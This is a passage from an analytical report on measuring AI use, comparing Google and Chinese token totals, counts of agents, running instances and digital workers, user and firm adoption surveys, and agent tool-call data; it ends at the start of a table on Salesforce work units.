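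Google's narrower series counts the tokens that customers process with Google's own models through APIs. Most of its figures come from quarterly earnings calls: Pichai's remarks of October 2025, Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, and Pichai's *Q1 2026 earnings call* and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (both 2026). The May 2026 figure is from I/O, and the latest is from ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026), a report in Kannada.

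| Period | Tokens per minute | Equivalent over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | 0.30 quadrillion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 10 billion | 0.43 quadrillion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16 billion | 0.69 quadrillion |
| May 2026 | 19 billion | 0.82 quadrillion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 22 billion | 0.95 quadrillion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 32 billion | 1.38 quadrillion |

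This series has grown more steadily, by 38% to 60% each quarter. It rose from 7 to 32 billion, a factor of 4.6, although ETV Bharat reports a fourfold annual increase. By the third quarter of 2026, API customers were processing about as many tokens as all of Google had a year earlier.

The two series can be compared for May 2026:

19 billion × 60 × 24 × 30 ≈ 0.82 quadrillion tokens in 30 days,

which is 26% of the 3.2 quadrillion. The same calculation for October 2025 gives 23%. If Google counts tokens in the same way in both series, about three-quarters of its total comes from elsewhere, such as Search, the Gemini app and its own staff. Google's internal developer tools alone processed more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May, up from half a trillion in March. Over 30 days that is 90 trillion, or about 3% of the total, if Google includes internal use at all.

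The 26% share assumes that both series count tokens the same way. If the broader series left out cached input and the API series included it, customers' real share would be smaller. Pichai has also changed his wording from "direct API use by our customers" to "our model APIs", although in July he treated the figures as one series by comparing the new 22 billion with the earlier 16 billion.

### China's daily count

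China's figures come from the government's National Data Administration, whose head, Liu Liehong, has announced most of them. TechNode (2025) reported his figure for June 2025, and Zhang (2026) reported the later ones. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) gives the figure for the start of 2025.

| Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion |
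| Start of 2025 | Just over 1 trillion |
| End of June 2025 | Over 30 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion |

The often-quoted thousandfold increase starts from a very small base. ByteDance's model Doubao processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, more than 1,500 times as many as at its launch, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). It therefore processed at most 120 billion a day when it launched in the spring of 2024, about as many as all of China had processed daily a few months earlier.

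The administration has also published a total for 2025 of about 21.1 quadrillion tokens. That averages 58 trillion a day, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for specific dates. Officials described the year's growth as exponential, but steady exponential growth from 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day would give an annual total of only 7.8 quadrillion. Even linear growth would give only 18.4 quadrillion, and the June figure is well below the level that linear growth would have reached by then.

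Splitting the year at the end of June makes the mismatch clearer. If daily volume rose in a straight line from 1 to 30 trillion tokens in the first half, that half contributed 2.8 quadrillion. The remaining 18.3 quadrillion would require an average of 99 trillion a day over the 184 days of the second half. But Liu gave 100 trillion as the daily level at the end of the year. Volume would have had to more than triple within days of the June figure and then stay flat until December.

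The annual total may therefore have wider coverage than the daily figures, or the administration may have added companies during the year without revising the earlier figures. Xinhua describes the figures for late 2025 and March 2026 as separate from the report containing the annual total, but People's Daily Online's *中国トークン呼び出し量、2025年に約2京1100兆に* (2026) attributes both the annual total and the rise from 1 to 100 trillion to that report. iiMedia Research's *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026), from a Chinese consultancy, makes the mismatch larger by estimating the total for 2025 at 24.6 quadrillion, or 67 trillion a day.

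It is also hard to tell whose tokens these are. SUFE claims that China's cloud platforms together process far fewer than 140 trillion tokens a day. This is difficult to reconcile with the figures for Doubao, whose volume grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026. At a steady tenfold annual rate, Doubao would have processed about 100 trillion tokens a day in March, about 70% of the national total.

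SUFE compares China's total, which presumably includes chatbots and other products, with only Google's API volume of 14 trillion tokens a day. Google's broader total was already about 42 trillion a day in October 2025 and reached 103 trillion in May 2026. Many of those tokens served people outside the United States, so they can't be used to compare the two countries. But the gap between Google and all of China is much smaller when measured by Google's broader total than by its API volume.

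### From 140 to 500 trillion

In late August 2026, news outlets began to report that China had passed 500 trillion tokens a day by June. This would be a 3.6-fold increase in three months, or 53% a month. In the three months before that, the total had risen by 40%, or 12% a month, according to Liu's remarks as reported in *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu, 2026).

The 500 trillion figure seems to have first appeared on 27 August in Securities Times' *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, a short news item that credits CCTV Finance, a channel of the state broadcaster. The item doesn't define the figure or name an agency as its source. In September, Lianhe Zaobao's *中国日均词元调用量破500万亿 应用将覆盖2万企业* (2026) and People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) repeated it in articles on an industry ministry plan for AI in software. Neither article attributes the figure to the ministry, though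 its placement next to the plan makes it look official. People's Daily introduces it only with "data show". In mid-November, Yicai also credited CCTV Finance and presented 500 trillion as the latest figure, without mentioning that it dated from June.

Officials and state researchers continued to use the March figure of 140 trillion. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reported that Wei Liang, deputy head of a state research academy, cited it in July. Xing (2026) used it in an article about an August conference at which Liu spoke on tokens. In November, a government-backed blue book gave the same number, citing the administration's monitoring data, according to Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026).

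CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, gives a lower figure for June of over 175 trillion tokens a day, according to ITHome's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. That is 25% more than in March and fits the earlier trend far better than 500 trillion does.

Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) and TMTPost both report that Doubao was processing about 180 trillion tokens a day, which is more than CCID's 175 trillion for the whole country. That isn't possible if both counts use the same definition. ByteDance may include cached input, internal use or calls from abroad that CCID leaves out.

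The 500 trillion figure avoids this contradiction but requires very fast growth outside Doubao. If Doubao went from about 100 to 180 trillion tokens a day between March and June, all other Chinese models together went from about 40 to 320 trillion, an eightfold increase. Some rivals were growing quickly. Tencent reported that its Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). But this compares only two launch weeks, so it is weak evidence about Tencent's total volume and even weaker evidence about other companies'.

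Growth in computing capacity is another check on the June figure. China's capacity for AI rose by 50.9% between the end of 2025 and June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Over the same period, tokens rose fivefold if the June figure is 500 trillion, and 1.75-fold if it is 175 trillion. Each unit of capacity would then have processed 3.3 times as many tokens as six months earlier under the higher figure, and 1.2 times as many under the lower one. A gain of 3.3 times is possible because agents resend long texts and cached tokens need little computing, so a count that includes cached tokens can grow much faster than the hardware.

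On this evidence, a change of definition or coverage probably explains much of the jump from 140 to 500 trillion. The best test would be to compare March and June figures from one agency, using the same definition and the same companies. If the March figure on the June definition were about 400 trillion, most of the increase would disappear, whereas if it were still 140 trillion, the growth would be real. It would also help to have a list of the companies in each count, their monthly volumes and how they treat cached input. Until someone publishes such data, it is safer to end the official series in March 2026 than to add the 500 trillion figure to it.

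### Whether tokens measure use

The Decoder argues that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort and doesn't directly indicate how many people use its AI or benefit from it. Tokens per request can rise while the number of requests stays the same. The Decoder also points out that Google doesn't report text, image, audio and video tokens separately.

Doubao had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Its 180 trillion tokens a day come to about 470,000 per monthly user, or several novels' worth of text. Most of this can't be conversation that people read, so it must come largely from business customers, agents, hidden reasoning and text that the model reads repeatedly.

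But a token total isn't a good measure of computing effort either, because it counts a cached token the same as an output token, and a small model's token the same as a large model's. If cached input grows faster than other tokens, the total will overstate growth in both computing and use.

Defenders of token totals often cite the use of tokens in billing. The National Data Administration calls tokens "measurable, priceable and tradable", and Liu describes them as a "settlement unit" between AI suppliers and the companies that buy from them. Providers that charge by the token have to record every one, so the data already exist and customers have a reason to dispute errors. In one November livestream, a Chinese presenter sold 100,000 monthly memberships of an Alibaba office tool in half an hour, which Global Times equates to about 2 trillion tokens. That is 20 million tokens per member. Totals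 based on such sales could overstate the number of tokens processed, because customers may never use all the tokens they pay for.

Officials and executives have treated the total as evidence of adoption. Huang (2026) reported in *統計局：截至3月詞元日均調用量破140萬億，比上年末增四成* that Mao Shengyong, deputy head of China's National Bureau of Statistics, cited the figure of 140 trillion tokens a day as a sign that businesses were using AI on a large scale. Pichai called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of adoption. Alphabet more cautiously told its investors that tokens were one way to measure growth.

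Some evidence supports the proxy. In two cases, tokens and requests or orders grew by roughly similar factors. In the year to May 2026, daily requests to the Gemini app grew more than sevenfold, about as much as Google's total tokens. The app's monthly users grew from 400 million to 900 million, so most of the increase came from more requests per user. A Chinese data company told Xing that its daily tokens rose from under 3 billion at the start of 2026 to between 40 and 50 billion, while its orders grew from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

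The match doesn't always hold, and the error can go in either direction. Requests to the Gemini app tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025, yet Google's total tokens rose by only a third between July and October. The app may have been too small a part of Google's total to affect it much. For the same reason, the close match the following year may have been partly a coincidence.

The billing argument is strongest for tokens that someone pays for, because an API customer who buys a million tokens presumably expects them to be worth the price. Google's AI summaries in Search appear without a separate request, and 2.5 billion people see them each month. Google could raise its broader total by showing more summaries, whether or not anyone reads them, but that wouldn't raise its API volume. The API series is therefore the better guide to demand from businesses, though it covers only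 about a quarter of Google's tokens.

The number of large customers has also grown. In October 2025, nearly 150 Google Cloud customers had each processed about a trillion tokens in the previous 12 months, and by July 2026 nearly 500 had each processed more than that. More than 2,000 businesses had each processed over 100 billion tokens. These counts suggest that the growth doesn't all come from a handful of heavy users.

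Even paid token volume can underestimate demand when computing capacity is scarce. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google still couldn't meet all the demand for its models. While that is true, growth in Google's token total depends partly on how quickly it installs chips and improves its software, and demand may be growing faster than the total.

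## Counting users, agents and running instances

A trillion tokens can come from a billion short chats or from a few thousand agents that reread long files all day. Counting the AIs at work therefore requires a separate measure. But "number of AIs" can mean at least six things, and published figures for them range from 30 to more than 100 million.

### Six meanings of one number

The table shows all six counts for an invented insurance company that uses agents to handle claims.

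| What is counted | What adds one to the count | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Products on the market | A developer releases an agent product | 3 products in use |
| Configured agents | A customer sets up an agent with its own instructions and permissions | 200 |
| Registered accounts | A person or firm signs up | 5,000 |
| Active agents | A configured agent does some work during the period | 60 this week |
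| Running instances | A stream of work is in progress at that moment | 12 at 10 a.m. |
| Possible instances | The hardware has room for another stream | 400 |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 agent products that were available at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates found with the help of language models. An agent qualified only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and change things on a computer. It also had to be open to the public, usable without software engineering and suited to general tasks. Finally, it needed strong public interest, such as 10,000 searches, or a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, qualified because it can do general tasks through code, while GitHub Copilot, a narrower coding tool, did not.

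AIAgentsList.com, which uses a looser definition, lists over 600 "agentic" products, 20 times as many. Staufer and colleagues also changed their criteria after the 2024 edition to cover fewer systems in more depth, so the difference between the two editions doesn't measure market growth.

Customers can create a huge number of agents with one product. Microsoft Copilot Studio, which customers use to build their own agents, is a single entry among the 30. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its platform for monitoring agents. Some of those come from other companies' products, and the total could include agents that someone set up once and never used again.

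Accounts can also be inactive, and one person can have several. For ChatGPT, the closest public figure is the number of paying customers, which had passed 100 million by December 2026, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). This figure excludes free accounts. In February, OpenAI had reported over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. The December figure combines both groups, so the number of paying customers grew about 1.7-fold from a February total of over 59 million.

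Figures for active agents are the hardest to find. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in mid-2026, but that is a count of people, each of whom could have used one agent that week or many.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj describes the same platform in *AI is now building AI*. But Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes of "over 30,000" agents at the company. This may well be true, since the company's total must be at least as large as the platform's, but a reader could easily mistake it for a count of all the agents at Anthropic.

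Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents that month. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each averaged one decision about every 80 seconds, which suggests that most were working rather than idle. If some came from other platforms, the agents on this one made decisions less often.

### When an instance is running

Chan and colleagues distinguish instances by context window and user. Counting running instances also requires a rule for when an instance starts and stops. A workable rule is to count an instance as running while the model processes input or generates output for it, or while it waits for the result of a tool call.

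Under this rule, a paused conversation isn't running, because a chat is only stored text between a person's messages. If someone keeps a chat open for eight hours and receives ten replies that take 20 seconds each, the model works for 200 seconds. For chats like this one, a count of open chats would on average be 144 times as high as a count of running ones. An agent waiting for a person's approval isn't running either. An agent waiting ten minutes for a software test to finish is still running, though it uses almost no AI computing in the meantime. Someone planning chip purchases might prefer to leave that agent out, but someone supervising agents would want to include it because it will carry on without further instructions.

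Agents that start other agents are harder to count. If an agent splits a task among fifty subagents, each with its own context window, there are 51 instances, but the customer still has one agent working on one task. Suppose the subagents all run at the same time for six minutes. Together they do five hours of work, the same amount a single agent would do by running for five hours. Leaving aside the first agent, both designs add the same amount to the average number of instances running over the day, but the one with subagents has fifty times as many starts and a peak fifty times as high. A developer can therefore greatly increase the number of starts or the peak without giving agents any more work.

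Agent-hours, the total time all instances spend running, are less sensitive to such design choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours, or about 89 hours each. Ninety agents working for about nine hours each would have used the same number of agent-hours. Sessions are a coarser unit, because a session in which one agent orchestrates others can involve many instances. In its research on Claude Code, Anthropic counts such orchestration as one of the nine kinds of work into which it sorts sessions.

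A persistent agent may outlast the model it runs on. OpenAI's personal agent Dots can use a computer and connected apps to prepare documents or watch for price changes, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian report. If OpenAI replaces the model behind such an agent but keeps its memory, permissions and tasks, the customer still has the same configured agent. Each period of work is a separate running instance. It makes sense to record the model as a property of each instance, because if it were part of the agent's identity, every upgrade would look as if millions of agents had disappeared and millions of new ones had replaced them.

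Persistent agents also widen the gap between the number of agents configured and the number running. Suppose ten million of them each spend one minute every hour checking a price. All ten million are active every day, but on average only about 167,000 are running at any moment.

The last difficulty is batching. A server usually loads the model's parameters once and calculates the next token for many users together. If one loaded copy serves 64 users in a batch, counting loaded copies would give one instance, but there are 64, because each user has a separate context and receives different output.

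The operator can change the size of the batch. Suppose that 64 streams each produce 50 tokens a second, but 128 streams each produce only 30. Doubling the number of instances then raises total output by only 20%, from 3,200 to 3,840 tokens a second. A count of running instances is therefore a poor measure of the work done unless it comes with their speed.

### Starts and duration

The earlier formula for the number of running agents, the rate of starts multiplied by the average duration, is Little's law from queueing theory. It holds even if runs start at irregular intervals, as long as the measurement period is much longer than a typical run. With ten million runs a day, an average of about 104,000 instances are running if each run lasts 15 minutes, and about 417,000 if each lasts an hour.

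Most people work in the daytime, so the average over 24 hours can be well below the number at busy times. If all ten million 15-minute runs happen in the same eight hours, an average of about 313,000 are running at once during those hours. "At any one time" could mean either average, or the number at a typical moment.

A count at one moment also overrepresents long runs relative to their share of starts. Suppose that 99% of the ten million daily runs last five minutes and 1% last a full day. At any moment, about 34,000 short runs and 100,000 long ones would be in progress, so the long runs would make up about three-quarters of the count. A survey of running agents would give a misleading picture of what people usually ask agents to do, even if it counted every agent correctly.

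By the same relation, Anthropic's figure of 30,000 is consistent with very different numbers of runs started per day. If a run lasts 15 minutes on average, staff and other agents start about 2.9 million runs a day on that platform. If it lasts eight hours, they start 90,000. A second figure, for either starts or average duration, would show whether later growth came from more assignments or from longer ones.

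### Estimating instances from tokens

Token totals cover far more of the world than counts of instances do, so it is tempting to convert one into the other. The disputed Chinese figure of 500 trillion tokens a day can serve as an illustration. It equals about 5.8 billion tokens a second. Assume that each stream produces 50 tokens of output a second. If every token is output,

5.8 billion ÷ 50 ≈ 116 million streams.

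If only one token in sixteen is output, the result is about 7 million. Both the speed and the share of tokens that are output are assumptions, so neither result is an estimate of how many AIs are running in China.

The sixteenfold gap arises because the two calculations treat input differently. The first assumes that the model takes as long to read a token as to write one. In practice it reads many tokens in parallel, and cached input takes even less time. If the model reads fifteen tokens for each one it writes, a stream with 50 output tokens a second adds 800 tokens a second to the total. Dividing 5.8 billion by 800 gives the 7 million. Reading does take some time, so the number of busy streams would be somewhat higher.

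The share of output can be even lower. In the earlier example, an agent that resends a growing text at each of 20 steps uses 390,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, so one token in forty is output. If all 500 trillion tokens came from such agents, there would be 2.9 million streams. A shift from chat to agents can therefore raise the token total while the number of streams falls.

Agents also spend time waiting for tools, so only some running instances are producing tokens at any moment. If an agent writes for a quarter of its running time, the 7 million streams correspond to about 29 million running agents. Converting a token total into a number of running agents requires the share of tokens that are output, the speed of a stream and the share of time agents spend waiting. Providers could measure all three, but a token total doesn't include them.

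### How many agents the hardware could run

Estimates of how many agents existing hardware could support usually count "digital workers", a unit equal to about the amount of work one person does in a working day. A single instance may equal several digital workers if it is fast and runs around the clock, or less than one if it is slow.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a central estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI in autumn 2025, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. It starts by estimating in two ways how many tokens OpenAI's model GPT-5 could produce in a day. The first estimate is based on hardware. OpenAI had roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day at realistic utilisation. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second is based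 on the messages ChatGPT sent, around 4 billion a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, with a quarter added for API customers, that is 20 trillion tokens. The combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The next step is to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI had about 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 may get less done per token than a person does. In software tests by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The central estimate of 7 million combines the two approaches.

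Other conversions start from the same hardware. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already solve. Older estimates compare the hardware's computation with that of a human brain. The table also includes a simple count of streams running all day at 50 tokens a second, which assumes that all 19 trillion tokens are output.

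| Basis of the conversion | One unit requires | Units on OpenAI's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on software tasks | 0.8–8 million tokens a day | 2.4–24 million |
| Continuous stream | 4.3 million tokens a day | 4.4 million |
| H100 time per hour of expert labour | 4 H100-hours a day | 2.9 million |
| Computation of a human brain | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 116,000 |

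The highest result is about 700 times the lowest for the same hardware. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from how a worker is defined, and a more accurate count of chips would reduce it only slightly.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026. This doesn't confirm Epoch AI's similar figure of 7 million, which is for OpenAI alone. If half of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 were used for inference, and each supported as many workers as Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI, the world total would be nearly 120 million.

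The two sources also define a worker differently. 01.me's worker writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens per second, which is 12 times the human thinking speed in Epoch AI's first conversion. One of 01.me's methods also starts from what customers spend on AI, about $90 billion a year, so it measures how much work they pay for rather than how much the chips could do.

Epoch AI's estimate has a similar problem because the calculation from messages uses actual traffic, and the hardware could have supported more if some chips were idle. Epoch AI also stresses that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million employees, since the figure applies only to tasks that AI can perform. The figure is most useful as an order of magnitude. Seven million digital workers at OpenAI would be more than the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, but a tiny fraction of the world's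 workforce.

### Counting people

User counts measure how widely people have adopted AI and are easier to interpret than agent counts. OpenAI has published ChatGPT's weekly user count since 2023. IT之家 lists 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September and October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* attributes the latest figure to an OpenAI product manager. No outside body is required to check these figures, and a person with separate work and private accounts might be counted twice.

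Use can grow faster than the number of users. Daily messages on ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, according to Epoch AI. Weekly users grew about 3.5-fold between August 2024 and July 2025. The periods don't match exactly, but the average user was clearly sending more messages.

Few users have an instance running at any given moment. At 50 tokens a second, a 4,000-token message takes 80 seconds to write, so at 4 billion messages a day, ChatGPT is writing about 3.7 million replies at once. With 800 million weekly users, that is one running reply for every 216 people. The ratio would change quickly if more users left agents running in the background, even if the number of users stayed the same.

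### Counting firms

The most closely watched figure for firms comes from a U.S. Census Bureau survey. Every two weeks, the bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which also covers tasks such as marketing and accounting.

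The reported share of firms using AI rose from 10% in September 2025, under the old question, to 17.3% in November, under the new one, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organisation. The old series had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). At that pace, it would have risen by less than one point in two months, so the new question's broader wording probably explains almost all of the 7.3-point jump. A chart joining the two series would show more growth in those two months than in the whole previous year.

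Within the new series, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the survey's results. The bureau then changed the wording again. An executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. Changes of that size also occur between surveys with identical wording, so the new name seems to have made little difference so far. The 2025 revision had a large effect because it changed which uses counted.

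The share also depends on whether a small firm counts as much as a large one. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of US firms used AI, and these firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper. The second figure weights each firm by its number of employees, so it can include workers who don't use AI themselves. It is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. By October 2026, the rate was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% among those with one to four, according to Willison's averages of six surveys.

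*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher adoption rate of 69%, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey covered different countries and respondents from the Census Bureau's and asked different questions, so the gap between the two can't be read as growth. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. The adoption rate counts a firm where one manager uses a chatbot for that long the same as a firm that runs thousands of agents day and night.

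## Counting what agents do

A count of actions would distinguish heavy users of AI from light ones, which an adoption rate does not. But "action" has no standard definition, and published figures mix at least three meanings.

### Three levels of action

The broadest definition of an agent's action includes every tool call, even one that only reads data. A narrower definition includes only calls that change something outside the model, such as editing a file. The narrowest includes only completed tasks or transactions, such as a repaired program or a paid order.

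Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent searches the code four times, reads nine files, edits three, runs the tests three times and saves the result to the project's shared history. Another agent buys a train ticket. It runs five searches, opens four pages, reserves a seat and pays.

| What counts as an action | Bug fix | Ticket purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Any tool call | 20 | 11 |
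| A call that changes something | 4 | 2 |
| A completed task | 1 | 1 |

Some calls are hard to classify. A test run usually leaves the program unchanged, but some researchers treat running code as an action, which would raise the count for the bug fix from four to seven.

The first two counts also depend on how developers design the tools. If the railway offers one tool that reserves and pays in a single call, the purchase involves one change instead of two. If it splits the booking into separate tools for the seat, the passenger's name, the payment and the confirmation, there could be four. An agent that uses an ordinary web browser might need forty clicks and keystrokes, each a tool call, to buy the same ticket. One call can also make many changes, as when an agent writes a short script that edits 500 files and runs it.

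Tool calls can also fail. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) defines a success rate over all N calls that agents make:

success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ N,

where s is 1 if the tool exists and runs successfully, and 0 otherwise. Calls to tools that the model has made up therefore count as failures. An agent that succeeds only on its tenth attempt has made ten calls with the effect of one, so a total of attempted calls can rise because agents have become less reliable. A successful call may still be a mistake, such as a ticket for the wrong day. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a stricter test, in which the tool and all the details passed to it have to match a known correct answer.

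### Published tools as a substitute

Nobody has a log of everything agents do, so *How are AI agents used?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines the tools that developers publish for them. AISI looked for MCP servers, small programs that each give agents access to one or more tools through the Model Context Protocol. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. AISI kept only projects with at least one GitHub star, then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove documentation and unrelated code. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

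The same model sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse or plan, and action tools change something outside the model. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools without seeing the model's answers, and their classifications matched the model's 81% of the time.

AISI estimated use from monthly download counts on NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software packages. It found download data for 3,854 servers, a fifth of the total. Monthly downloads rose 175-fold, from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, while the number of tools rose 36-fold.

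| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

The action share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, mainly because of tools that control a browser or a whole computer. (AISI's own summary of *How are AI agents used?* gives the starting share as 24%.) Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

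These percentages depend on how developers divide a server's functions into tools. The registries record downloads per server, so AISI counts each download as one use of every tool on that server. If a server with two reading tools and a browser server with 18 action tools each had 100 downloads, action tools would account for 1,800 of 2,000 uses, or 90%. If the browser server's developer merged the 18 tools into six, the share would fall to 75%. A few popular servers could have a large effect, because 13 servers account for 79% of downloads on NPM. The shift towards action is probably real, since computer-control tools gained the most downloads, but the exact share of action tools is much less certain.

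Downloads can also differ from use. A programmer who sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine may download the same server again, while someone who turns on a ready-made connector in a chatbot downloads nothing. AISI warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. It therefore relies on trends and shares rather than the absolute number of downloads.

The number of published tools is also an imperfect measure. AISI recorded each server's tools only once and dated them by the server's creation, so a tool that a developer added in August to a server from January counts from January. This makes the early totals too high and understates growth. But tools have also become easier to make, so some of the growth in supply may have little to do with demand. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

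### Fields of use and general-purpose tools

Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools, and servers in this field account for 90% of downloads. Business, finance and customer service together account for 18% of tools but 5% of server downloads. Scientific research accounts for 5% of tools and 3% of server downloads. The download sample leans towards programmers. On Smithery, which also records the use of remotely hosted servers, the IT share is about 80%. About half of PyPI's downloads of action tools came from the United States, a fifth from Western Europe and 5% from China, though PyPI's users are mostly Western.

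AISI also examined how consequential the work is, using a US survey that asks employees how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation or finances. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than the general pattern predicts. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold growth was about as fast as for tools in general, so it isn't clear that payments became a larger part of what agents can do.

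The growing use of general-purpose tools makes all these sector figures less informative. A general-purpose tool gives an agent access to an open environment, such as the whole web or a computer's command line. They make up only 14% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the study period.

Suppose agents at a group of clinics book 1,000 appointments a day with a dedicated scheduling tool. The clinics then replace the tool with a browser, and the agents book 3,000 a day on the clinics' websites. A count by tool would show medical use falling to zero and IT use growing, even though medical use had tripled. Some of the 90% IT share may well be other kinds of work done with browsers and file tools.

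AISI acknowledges that its method can't meaningfully classify what agents do with general-purpose tools. It suggests tracking "skills", published instructions that tell an agent how to combine its tools for a particular job. In the clinic example, a skill for booking appointments would still show which field the agent was working in. But AISI expects its method to stop being useful if agents start to write their own tools as they need them.

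### Tool calls at one developer

Model providers can see tool calls directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Nearly 50% were for software engineering. The figure in AISI's download data is much higher, at 90%, but that is a share of installations rather than of calls to one company's models.

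A category's share of calls can differ from its share of jobs. For example, if software made up 20% of jobs, and software jobs took 20 calls on average while other jobs took five (invented figures), software would account for 50% of calls. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents work with many steps for this reason. It can't correct for this because it can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions.

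In the same sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when there was none, so 73% is probably too high. The share of calls with apparent human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions only in its own products. In its coding agent Claude Code, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped stayed at about 45 seconds in late 2025, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This rise is better evidence of what people trust agents to do than of total activity. If the other 999 stretches each took 45 seconds, lengthening the longest one from 25 to 45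 minutes would add less than 3% to the total working time.

Anthropic published these shares without the total number of tool calls, so they show what kinds of action its customers' agents take but not how many actions they take.

### Salesforce's work units

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, publishes a running total of "agentic work units". *The Agentic Work Unit* defines the unit as one discrete task that an AI agent accomplishes, but gives as examples "a prompt processed, a reasoning chain completed, or—most importantly—a tool invoked". These are mostly steps rather than completed tasks, so on a literal reading, one customer question that involves all three could count as three units.

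| Quarter ending | Work units | Growth over previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
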